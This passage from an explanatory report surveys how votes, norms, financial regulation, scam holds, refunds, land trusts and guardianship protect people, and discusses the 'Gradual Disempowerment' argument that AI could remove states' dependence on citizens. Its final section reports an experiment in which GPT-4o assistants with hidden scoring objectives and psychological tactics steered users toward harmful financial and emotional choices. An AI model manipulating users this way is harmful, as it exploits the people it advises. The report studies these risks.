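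The same case shows that norms can fail to protect people. Most societies hold that it is wrong to abandon the helpless, and this norm is the only explanation that covers all three groups, including people with no relatives. But German doctors had been taught it too, and many took part. The effect of norms is also hard to test, because they tend to be strongest where the protected group also has the support of voters and relatives.

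### Whether protection depends on being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people because they need people to function. A government needs workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it, so it has reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. It also relies on officials and police, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence, though less visible than elections, may do more to control the state.

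AI could remove a government's dependence on its people. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes on the resulting profits can pay for the state. If they run the surveillance and the weapons, a government has less to fear from a mutiny or a revolt. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose little by ignoring the results. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, if each ministry and company chooses AI over people because it is cheaper and better.

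Children fit this account easily, because a state that wants workers in 20 years has to feed and teach them now. Retired people fit less directly. Breaking a promise to pensioners would alarm the workers who are paying for their own pensions, and the state needs those workers. Severely disabled people are the hardest case, since many have never worked and never will. A defender of the argument can answer that parents and siblings who work and vote protect them, and this is often true. Today's dependants live among people the state needs. If it needed nobody, the relatives would lose their leverage at the same time, so the good treatment of these groups is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues than it first appears.

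Their main example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and has little need to tax its citizens. They argue that such governments can be less responsive. Economists and political scientists disagree about this. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), finds that oil income has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect.

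Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment either. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care, while the migrants who do most of the country's private-sector work have far fewer rights. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved. Workers are protected by being able to withhold their work, which both of these groups could do only at great risk. In the Brazilian experiment, voting machines led to better health care for poor people without making them any more useful to the economy. Votes must therefore give people some power that does not depend on their economic usefulness, at least while politicians still have to obey the count. AI that could persuade people to vote against their own interests would weaken that power, even if the voting process stayed the same.

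So votes and norms have never had to protect people's interests by themselves, but it goes too far to claim that people have been served only because they were needed. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that under the obvious remedy, in which the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them. Even a protected entitlement to that income is then only as safe as the government's willingness to keep paying it.

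Norway is the most hopeful precedent. It was already a democracy with a large welfare state when companies found oil there in 1969, and it kept both as the oil money came in. This suggests that protections are more likely to last if people establish them while they still have bargaining power. But Norway's ministers, judges and soldiers are Norwegians, with parents who draw pensions and children at school, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in these roles.

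## Measured effects of rules on sellers and advisers

Governments sometimes ban profitable ways of exploiting people. Economists have measured what several of these rules achieved and checked whether sellers recovered the lost revenue elsewhere, as banks' lobbyists and some supporters of regulation warned they would.

### Limits on credit card fees

In May 2009 the US Congress passed a credit card law, the CARD Act. From February 2010, a bank could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, it generally could not charge more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the previous six payments was also late. The law also made banks put payments towards the debt with the highest interest rate first, which made it much cheaper to shop with a balance transfer card.

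Congress acted during a financial crisis, when fees and lending were changing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues therefore compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. If fees fell by 6 points on consumer cards and 1 point on business cards, for example, they would attribute a 5-point drop to the law. The two kinds of card are very similar, since banks check the owner's personal credit score and hold the owner personally liable for both, and many people use business cards for private spending. In records of 160 million accounts at eight large banks, fees on the two moved in parallel before the law.

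Customers with credit scores below 660, roughly the bottom 30%, saved about $58 a year per account, while those with higher scores saved about $8. Similar savings across all American credit card debt would total $11.9 billion a year. Most of the saving for low-score customers came from fees for exceeding the limit, which fell almost to zero. Banks mostly kept letting customers exceed their limits but stopped charging for it. Late fees fell less, then gradually rose again as more customers became liable for the $35 fee. Customers did not pay late more often when late fees fell.

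Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest charges, annual fees or other fees to compensate, or that they lent less. But the estimate is imprecise. Banks could have recovered up to 61% of the lost fees through interest without the study detecting it, which would still have left customers with more than a third of the savings. The study would also have missed a bank that raised rates on both kinds of card at once. Another study they cite found that banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue when a different law capped what shops pay them for debit card transactions.

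Unlike the sellers in the model of hidden fees, card companies had profits that the law could reduce. Before the law, they earned 7.9% of the balance a year on customers with credit scores below 620, compared with 1.6% on customers as a whole. So the money came largely out of the banks' profits, and sophisticated customers did not have to pay to protect naive ones. The data end less than two years after the main rules took effect, which is too early to rule out new kinds of fee. Scott Nelson's *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (2025) also concludes that the law left customers better off.

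### Loyalty and pay for advisers

A fiduciary duty is one way to regulate bad advice, which, unlike a late fee, has no price to cap. Courts in some American states hold brokers to this duty, and courts in others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference to study sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now and can draw an income later. Savers who live just across a state border from each other are much alike, so a difference in what they buy probably reflects the law.

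The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. If that is a yearly gain, $100,000 that would have grown at 4% for 20 years ends up about $10,800 larger. The duty also reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%. This could hurt savers if the duty mainly adds paperwork, which honest firms also have to pay for, or help them if the risk of lawsuits mainly makes bad advice expensive and drives away firms that depend on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that both effects matter. Their simulations suggest that a stricter duty would improve advice further, and in the 2019 version they add that it would also reduce the number of firms. The gain in returns is an average for people who bought an annuity, so it does not show what happened to anyone who could no longer find an adviser.

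From the end of 2012, the United Kingdom banned companies that sold investments to the public from paying advisers a commission for recommending them, and clients had to pay for advice themselves. *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), an evaluation by the consultancy Europe Economics for the regulator, found that advisers then sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, although some clients paid more for the advice itself. The ban applied to the whole country at once, and advisers had to gain better qualifications at the same time, so these figures are weaker evidence of cause than a comparison of neighbouring areas with different rules. Even so, the ban probably caused the shift away from high-commission products, because the shift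 happened just as the commissions ended.

Critics predicted that people with small savings would lose access to advice. Europe Economics found little sign of a general shortage, and most advisers said they could take more clients. However, the government's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016) reported that the share of advice firms that wanted clients to have at least £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. The share of investment products sold without advice also rose, from about 40% to about two thirds in roughly three years. Some small savers therefore probably did lose their adviser. The harm depends on how good the advice was. Losing advice as poor as some of that in the Boston audits would do no harm, but someone who never starts a pension because nobody suggested it could lose far more than they would have paid in commission.

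### Compulsory counselling in Chicago

Lawmakers can also require people to get a second opinion before they sign. In September 2006 Illinois began testing this in ten Chicago postcode areas. Mortgage applicants with low credit scores, and some others who chose risky loans, had to show their offer to an independent housing counsellor. The counsellor explained the loan and reported to the state regulator. Borrowers could ignore the advice.

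Sumit Agarwal, Gene Amromin and colleagues report in *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (2014) that the trial cut mortgage lending in these areas by about half, largely because lenders that specialised in risky loans left. Defaults could therefore have fallen only because the riskiest loans had gone. In an earlier paper, *Do Financial Counseling Mandates Improve Mortgage Choice and Performance?* (2009), the same researchers accounted for the characteristics of the remaining borrowers and lenders, and still found that counselled borrowers with low credit scores defaulted about 4.5 percentage points less often than similar borrowers elsewhere.

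They attribute this mainly to lenders, who behaved differently once they knew that an outsider would read the contract. Some borrowers renegotiated their loans after counselling, but this mattered less. Others chose a safer loan to avoid having to see a counsellor. The policy might therefore have achieved much less if the counsellor had advised borrowers privately and reported to nobody.

The trial presumably also kept some people from getting loans they would have repaid. Lenders and residents protested that the state was cutting off credit to mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, and Illinois suspended the trial in January 2007.

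### Charging loyal customers more

British insurers used to raise the price each year for customers who renewed without shopping around, a practice called price walking. According to Linklaters' *Measures to protect loyal home and motor insurance customers*, 6 million loyal customers would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, or £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. Since January 2022, the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one, without customers having to do anything. Insurers must submit data on prices by how long customers have stayed, and a senior manager must confirm every year that the firm complies.

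Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed the results for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. In home insurance, the average gap between what existing and new customers paid fell from £95 to £49, with existing customers still paying more. In motor insurance, existing customers are safer drivers and should pay less than new ones. They paid only £21 less before the remedies and £109 less afterwards. But prices were rising quickly in these years, and the motor gap widened mostly because new customers lost their discounts.

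The evaluation estimated the effect of the rules by comparing groups of policies that had been subject to price walking with groups that had not. The rules reduced motor premiums by an average of £6.63, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59, but had no statistically significant effect on home insurance premiums. The FCA had predicted savings of £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion for motorists. The evaluation's central estimate for motorists is £1.6 billion. Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the people who gained were vulnerable people who found it hard to shop around or rich people who did not bother to. Some of those who lost may be poor people who used to switch every year to get the discount.

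Insurers also found a way to keep charging loyal customers more. For example, an insurer might have loyal customers who will pay £500 for policy A, while new customers will pay only £400. The rules forbid it to charge both prices for A, so it charges everyone £500 for A and launches a nearly identical policy B at £400. New customers buy B and existing ones stay on A, yet the insurer treats new and renewing buyers of each policy equally. In a few years it can raise the price of B and launch C.

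*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 8 million enquiries on Britain's largest price comparison website for motor insurance. After the rules took effect, the one-third of insurers with the most past customers went from offering about four products each to about six. Other insurers hardly changed their range. A typical customer who came back to the website a year after buying a policy would have paid 40% more by renewing it than by taking the cheapest quote. The figure is just over 20% after allowing for customers who had originally chosen a more expensive policy, perhaps for its features.

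Not all of that 20% is exploitation. Customers see about 60 quotes, and insurers keep revising them, so last year's cheapest policy will often no longer be the cheapest even if no insurer is taking advantage of loyalty. More tellingly, the extra cost was larger when the customer's insurer had launched a new product, because that insurer was now offering the same customer something cheaper. Coen and colleagues measured the gap only after the rules took effect, so loyal customers may still be better off than they were before. The rules also become harder to apply as products multiply. If a seller used AI to write a different contract for each customer, there might be no equivalent new customer to compare with.

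Insurers could also have recovered money by cutting quality, and Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence that they did. Average claim payments stayed stable, but motorists had to pay more of each claim themselves. The ratings company Fairer Finance thinks the rules sped up a trend towards stripped-down policies, and points out that the FCA's paper cites research that found the number of "essentials" policies had tripled.

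### Rules that only inform

The CARD Act also contained a rule of this kind, which allows an unusually direct comparison with its fee limits. Monthly statements had to show how long it would take to clear the debt with minimum payments, and the monthly payment that would clear it in three years. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of customers paying about the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. They calculate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved. Many people who bank online probably never saw the notice, so a more prominent one might have had a larger effect.

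Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly. Each volunteer got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

| Adviser earned more when the estimate was | Did the volunteer know? | Adviser's average suggestion | Volunteer's average estimate |
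|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | – | $16 | $14 |
| High | No | $20 | $17 |
| High | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Volunteers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with about $3 for those who were not, but their advisers had raised the suggestion by $4. The informed volunteers earned less than the others, and their advisers earned more. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, like the saver's adviser in the models of cheap talk. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned.

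The stakes in that experiment were small, and advisers could not refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure can therefore work by changing what the better-informed party does, even if the customer learns little from it. Frontier Economics' *Notice the difference* discusses an earlier FCA rule on insurance renewal notices. The rule had little effect on switching, and even reduced it in home insurance, but customers may still have saved between £39 million and £330 million, largely because insurers lowered their renewal prices.

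Sellers can also respond to a disclosure rule by switching to products it doesn't cover. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar found that when Indian regulators made insurance agents disclose their commission on one type of product, agents started recommending others that paid well and had no such requirement.

Financial education is meant to make customers more capable. *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (2022), by Tim Kaiser, Annamaria Lusardi and colleagues, combined the results of 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants in total. Courses improved knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and behaviour, such as saving and budgeting, by about 0.1. The improvement in behaviour would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

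This result is closer than it looks to that of an earlier review by Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer, *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (2014), which found that education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. If half the people in an experiment take a course that improves their behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations, the course explains only 0.25% of the variation. The two reviews disagree mainly about whether the benefit lasts. Fernandes and colleagues found that even long courses had almost no effect after 20 months. Kaiser and colleagues found no sign of such rapid fading, but few of their experiments followed people for more than two years. A cheap course may still be worth its cost, but it does little for someone facing a seller far more capable than any human, because moving up a few percentiles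 among humans barely narrows the gap.

### Why some rules worked better

| Rule | Removes the profit | Works if the customer pays no attention | Enforceable from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fee limits | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| UK commission ban | Yes, for commissions | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago loan review | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Fiduciary duty | Partly, through the risk of a lawsuit | Partly | With difficulty |
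| UK loyalty pricing rules | Only within one product | Yes | Mostly |
| Disclosure | No | Rarely | Yes, but only that the notice appeared |
| Financial education | No | No | – |

Removing the profit from exploiting customers appears to matter most. The loyalty pricing rules required no action from customers, and the regulator had the data to enforce them, but insurers could still profit from passive customers, so they redesigned their products. Disclosure rules are also easy to enforce, since an inspector can see whether the notice is on the page, but they usually achieve little unless sellers change their behaviour to avoid disclosing something embarrassing. Fiduciary duty fits this pattern less well. It improved what savers bought, even though a court has to judge whether advice was loyal, often years later and only if the client complains. The threat of an occasional large penalty may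 be enough to deter disloyal advice from firms that plan to stay in business.

Comparing seven rules from different markets cannot prove which feature made the successful ones work, and the studies measured different things. The successful rules also all applied to licensed firms that kept accounts and had something to lose. Such rules could have reached the businesses Niamh relied on, such as the messaging company, the bank and the cryptocurrency exchange, but not Niamh herself.

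## Limits on what a person can be talked into losing

Some protections work even after a swindler has completely convinced someone, because they limit what the victim can hand over or make somebody else bear the loss. They also hinder honest deals, and several have failed because the people running them were thieves.

### What a signature cannot give away

In the United States and many other countries, a minor can sign a contract and later undo it. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), a minor had paid $1,100 towards a used car when the engine failed, and vandals then wrecked the car. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let him have the $1,100 back without paying for the damage, and he did not have to prove that the seller had cheated him. The rule is crude, but it is hard to evade because it depends on age, which persuasion can't change. The drawback is that sellers refuse to give minors credit unless an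 adult signs too. Courts do make minors pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food, because sellers might otherwise refuse to supply them.

American law also forbids people to transfer their future Social Security benefits, and most creditors cannot seize them. A retiree can still send a swindler each month's payment once it reaches her account, so the law limits her loss to one payment at a time. It also stops her from borrowing against future benefits, even when she has a good reason to. Similar rules for private pensions can protect wrongdoers. In *Guidry v. Sheet Metal Workers* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that a union could not take the pension of an official who had embezzled from the union.

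Some lenders get round the ban by paying a lump sum and having the pensioner pass on each payment after it arrives. When investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as a pensioner for *Pension Advance Transactions* (2014), companies offered them deals with effective interest rates of about 27% to 46%.

A parent who expects a son to lose his inheritance can leave it in a spendthrift trust. A trustee might hold $400,000 and pay the son $1,500 a month. The son cannot sell the future payments, and most creditors must wait until the money reaches him. If the trustee charges 1% a year, the trust costs $4,000 a year to run and pays the son $18,000. The son also depends on the trustee's honesty.

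Requiring a judge to approve the sale of an entitlement is more flexible than banning the sale, but the judge may not look closely. Many people in Baltimore who had been poisoned by lead as children received their compensation in monthly payments, partly so that they could not lose it all at once. In *How companies make millions off lead-poisoned, poor blacks* (2015), the Washington Post reporter Terrence McCoy described a woman called Rose who sold payments with a present value of about $338,000 for less than $63,000. Maryland law required a judge's approval and independent advice, but federal regulators later alleged that the buyer had steered sellers to a lawyer it paid.

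### Delaying a suspicious payment

Most savings have no such protection, because people want to be able to spend them. A payment hold interferes less, since it only delays a withdrawal. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, allows a broker to hold a withdrawal for up to fifteen days, or longer with an extension, if the broker reasonably suspects that someone is exploiting an older client (Rininger, 2023). Brokers must also give older clients the chance to name a trusted contact.

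State regulators agreed on a similar model law in 2016, and 30 states had adopted its provisions by the end of 2020. If a 78-year-old client asks her investment adviser to send $60,000 to an unfamiliar account, the adviser may now phone her daughter, which privacy law used to make difficult. He may also hold the money for 15 to 25 days while his firm investigates and reports to the state. He does not have to do either, and the law provides no reward for acting or penalty for ignoring the warning signs.

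Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, compared changes in states that had adopted these laws with changes in states that had not yet done so. Cases of elder financial abuse that financial firms reported to the US Treasury fell by 3% of a standard deviation by the first year and 7% by the second. Another draft of the paper gives a fall of 0.3 cases a month per county by the second year and 0.6, or 15% of a standard deviation, by the fourth. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* describes the 15% figure as a 15% cut in abuse, but that would be right only if the standard deviation equaled the average number of cases.

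The laws seem to have prevented real losses, though modest ones, rather than only reducing reports because a phone call to the daughter cleared up innocent cases. Police data also showed a fall in financial crimes against older people, especially those involving larger sums. The effect was larger where older people were more isolated and where there were more advisers per person. Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory action against advisers, so there is no sign that advisers abused the new power.

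The head of Alabama's securities regulator said that contacting a trusted person resolved nine cases out of ten. This works badly if the trusted person is the thief. In one sample of reported cases, relatives were suspects in 36%, and the average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the offender, compared with $17,000 when the offender was a stranger. An adviser who suspects the trusted person does not have to call them.

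Most of these laws cover brokers and investment advisers, and only five states expressly covered all financial professionals, so a victim who pays straight from a bank account may get no help. The risk of lawsuits may still make banks more cautious. Gilfix and Gicqueau, in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, expect that alerts from a bank's AI fraud detection could become evidence of what the bank knew before it released a payment. More caution could help banks stop more thefts, but it could also lead them to question more customers who are in no danger.

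### When the victim will not believe it

A short hold saves the money only if the victim changes her mind before it ends. Niamh had Holder's trust for two months and could easily have waited another fifteen days.

Singapore therefore gave its police a stronger power. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, an officer can order banks to restrict a person's account if the officer reasonably believes that person is about to send money to a scammer, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). The order also covers credit, so the victim cannot borrow money to send instead. TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts* reports that police may use the power only when all efforts to convince the victim have failed. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and police can renew it five times, for about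 six months in total. Jamus Lim, an opposition politician, called the law a significant intrusion into private transactions but voted for it.

*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports that police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in force, two had reached the time limit, and police had lifted one because they judged the person no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police approved all ten requests. People have to apply for these withdrawals because banks said that automatically allowing some payments, such as small ones, would require major changes to their systems.

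Twelve orders are very few compared with the number of scams. Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, of which 4.7%, or about 790, cost the victim at least S$100,000. Victims made the transfers themselves in about 81% of all cases. Total losses fell by 18% from a year earlier to S$410.6 million, but twelve orders are too few to explain the fall. Ordinary warnings reach many more people. Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes an operation that disrupted more than 600 scams in two months and averted over S$38 million in potential losses.

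The small number of orders might mean that most victims listen once the police explain, perhaps because they know an order could follow. It might also mean that police rarely find a determined victim in time. The published figures do not show why there were so few orders, or what the two people did when theirs ran out. Someone has to notice a victim before the police can act, and swindlers try to prevent that. Goh Pei Ming, a senior minister of state, told parliament in September 2026 that some swindlers had coached victims on how to answer bank staff, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *反诈新法赋予警方限制账户权力 涉案者仍可提款应付日常开支*.

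### Refunding the victim

Since 7 October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This gives the receiving bank, which provided the fraudster's account, a much stronger reason to keep fraudsters out.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, reported that in its first nine months victims got back £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered. In 2023, under mostly voluntary arrangements, victims got back 67%. The two figures do not cover exactly the same cases, but the improvement is probably real, because banks can no longer choose whether to join the scheme.

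Banks warned that refunds would make customers careless. The regulator therefore lets a bank withhold up to £100 of each claim and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, though neither exception applies to someone whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud. The industry body UK Finance reported that cases of this kind of fraud fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while losses rose by 12%. If refunds had made many customers careless, the number of cases should have risen, although better checks by banks could have hidden some of the effect.

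Expecting a refund can make people careless only about dangers they suspect. Someone buying concert tickets from a stranger may well take the risk because the bank will cover the loss. Holder believed in her investment, so the prospect of getting £85,000 back is unlikely to be why she sent her life savings.

She might not have received even that. The British rule does not cover transfers to an account the victim controls, so a victim has no claim under it if she first moves money to her own cryptocurrency account and then sends it to the fraudster from there. Refunds also leave the fraudster with the money, and banks can pass the cost on to other customers. Singapore's government has resisted calls for a compensation fund. Goh pointed out that stolen money passes through so many accounts that it is hard to tell whose it was, and that police usually recover only a small part.

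### Land its owners could not sell

Bans on selling have been tested longest on Native American land. Many tribes already had their own protections. In the 1830s, the Creek and Cherokee passed laws against selling land without the national council's consent, and ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands* reports that tribal authorities executed some prominent leaders for breaking them.

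From 1887 the US government dismantled this system by dividing much of the tribes' shared land into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a household, and opening much of the rest to white settlers. Owners could use their plots but couldn't sell them until they received full title, which the government held in trust for 25 years or until a federal agent declared the owner "competent". In 1934 Congress stopped the process, so every plot still in trust stayed there. By then agents had converted about half of the plots to full title (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Property rights land use and economic development*, 2023).

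As a result, otherwise similar neighbouring plots have had different rules for most of a century. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2024), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare them. Plots with full title were 13% more likely to have buildings or other development and had 35% more land in cultivation. Agents might have converted the best land first, but in the 2020 version Dippel and colleagues found no observable differences in land quality within two-by-two-mile squares. The results also held when they used the owner's year of birth as a predictor of full title, since people born later received land later and were less likely to get full title before 1934.

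By a rough estimate, full title would add $973 to $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot. Without it, an owner cannot easily use the land as security for a loan or combine it with a neighbour's. The land also passes to all the heirs jointly, and they must agree before anyone can build. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2024) calculates that if every owner has three children, one plot has 243 heirs after about 120 years. Cleary's *Fractionation or Consolidation?* describes how the government spent most of a decade buying back small shares through a $1.9 billion fund.

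Some of this cost comes from poor administration and inheritance rules. Dippel and colleagues found that land owned by whole tribes, which individuals cannot sell either, was used more fully than the individual trust plots, though they do not claim to have isolated the cause. A 1955 law that allowed longer leases on trust land led more owners to keep it in trust, according to a study quoted in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Long-Term Leasing Act of 1955*. People are more willing to keep a protected entitlement if they can make good use of it.

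The satellite comparison measures how people use the land, regardless of who owns it now. A plot that a white farmer bought for a fraction of its value in 1915 counts as a success if it grows wheat today. Judging the protection also requires counting what the original owners would have lost without it. Suppose a plot is worth $100,000 with full title and $70,000 without the right to sell. The restriction is worth having if, without it, the owner would have more than a 30% chance of being cheated out of the land.

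The chance was high for many owners. *The Legacy of Allotment* (1995), by the law professor Judith Royster, puts the loss at about 27 million acres, or two thirds of all the land the government had allotted to individuals. Some owners presumably sold willingly for a fair price. But full title also made land taxable, and counties seized plots whose owners could not pay. From 1917, federal officials issued full title to many people who had not asked for it, because they assumed that anyone with less than half Native ancestry was competent.

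These labels helped dispossess Native people and did not measure anyone's ability to manage property. Officials controlled the land and income of people they called incompetent, while land owned by those they called competent could be taxed and sold. Even the trust plots were not entirely safe, because a 1902 law let heirs sell inherited land with official approval.

### The Osage and their guardians

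The Osage of Oklahoma kept the mineral rights under their land as common property, and each enrolled member received a headright, an equal share of the income. When companies struck oil, the Osage became very rich. David Grann writes in *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) that nobody could buy or sell a headright, so this income was almost as strictly protected as an entitlement can be.

In 1921 Congress tightened a system that assigned a guardian to anyone of half or more Osage ancestry who had not proved competent. Local courts appointed the guardians, who were usually white businessmen or lawyers. A guardian decided what his ward could buy and often sold it to her himself. Grann describes one who bought a car for $250 and resold it to his ward for $1,250. By one government estimate, guardians stole at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts before 1925. The judges and prosecutors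 who should have stopped them belonged to the same small circle.

Although a headright could not be sold, a husband could inherit it. The rancher William Hale arranged the murders of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew, so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to the nephew. In 1925 Congress barred people who were not Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone with half or more Osage ancestry. If Congress had written that rule in 1906, Hale would have had much less to gain.

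### Guardians today, and help without control

American courts still appoint guardians for adults who cannot manage their affairs, and some guardians steal from them. In *Guardianships* (2010), the GAO examined 20 cases in which guardians took a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. It picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common theft is. But the checks on guardians were clearly weak, because GAO investigators obtained guardianship certification in four states using false identities, one of them a dead person's.

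The Social Security Administration can appoint a representative payee, usually a relative, to receive benefits for someone who cannot handle them. In Iowa, Henry's Turkey Service acted as payee for men with intellectual disabilities whom it also employed and housed. The company kept most of their benefits and paid them about $65 a month for full-time work in a turkey plant, until officials closed their run-down bunkhouse in 2009. The men could not have signed away their benefits, but the government sent the money to the company on their behalf. A rule against appointing anyone who does business with the ward would have excluded this payee and many Osage guardians.

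Supported decision-making lets a person get help without handing over control. A supporter might explain a contract or help the person compare two flats, but the person still decides and signs. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must replace guardianship with such support. In 2018 Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults.

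One argument for this approach is that a supporter who cannot sign for the person has less opportunity to steal than a guardian. The approach also avoids sorting people into competent and incompetent, and lets them gain experience. Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome, had parents who wanted a guardian to keep her in a group home. In 2013 a Virginia court let her live with friends of her choice instead. The friends served as her guardians for a year and then became her supporters.

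Opponents worry about people who cannot express a preference, or whose illness temporarily distorts it. The UN committee says others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, but someone must decide what that is. A supporter can also manipulate the person into signing a deal, and the signature will make it look freely chosen. Few studies have measured whether people with supporters lose less money than people with guardians.

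Supported decision-making would also have left Holder free to pay Niamh. A person could guard against this by agreeing, before any swindler contacts her, that payments above a certain amount must wait until her supporter has seen them. This would delay payments as a broker's hold does, but she would choose the limit and the supporter herself, and no one would have to declare her incompetent.

### A market with room for people

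All of these protections rely on people being able to recognise a bad deal. That may be difficult if nobody understands what AI traders are doing. Brunnermeier proposes that financial regulators prepare for this by keeping separate markets, one for slow and simple trades and another for fast trading dominated by AI. Less sophisticated people could then trade without having to trade against AI. If the AI market malfunctioned, people could still trade in the other one.

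He is sceptical of simpler safeguards. An emergency switch that turned off all AI trading could itself cause a crash, because AI systems might by then be doing most of the buying and selling. The switch would be more credible if regulators had a working human market to fall back on. Requiring a person to approve large trades would achieve little if that person could not understand them, and someone who had to approve trades constantly would soon do it without looking. A separate human market would also keep people in practice, so that they could take over if needed.

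The cost is similar to that of the ban on selling trust land. With fewer traders in each market, it is harder to find a buyer at a good price, and savers would bear this cost every year in return for protection they might never need. Brunnermeier thinks it is worth giving up some efficiency in normal times to stop a crisis from spreading, but he presents his proposal as speculative, and nobody has estimated the cost.

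Regulators would also have to keep AI out of the slow market. They could easily block automated orders, but a person could still type in whatever an AI system at home recommended. Slower trading would remove that person's speed advantage, but not the advantage of understanding an investment better than the person on the other side of the trade. The separate market also wouldn't protect someone whom an AI salesman persuades to take her money out of it.

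## Experiments in which AI tries to manipulate people

Controlled experiments measure how well an AI system can talk people into choices that are bad for them, though mostly in short conversations with little at stake.

### What a hidden objective does

In a 2025 experiment, 233 adults consulted an AI assistant about imaginary decisions. Some decisions were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy. One option fitted the buyer's needs and budget, and the other three would harm her. Of the harmful options, one was a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, another had features she had not asked for and cost more than she could spend, and the third was cheap at first but came with a subscription that eventually exceeded her budget. Other participants faced emotional problems, such as criticism at work, where the bad options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

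All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. One manipulative assistant had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user ended up favouring one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and nothing for the best. A second had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics to choose from. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

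The researchers then compared the odds that a participant rated the targeted bad option above the best one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Decision | Hidden objective only | Hidden objective and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 5.24 times the odds with the neutral assistant | 7.96 times |
| Emotional | 5.52 times | 5.71 times |

These ratios compare odds, so a ratio of about five does not mean that five times as many people were misled. If, for example, 20% of people preferred the bad option after talking to the neutral assistant, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to 57%, and one of 7.96 to 67%.

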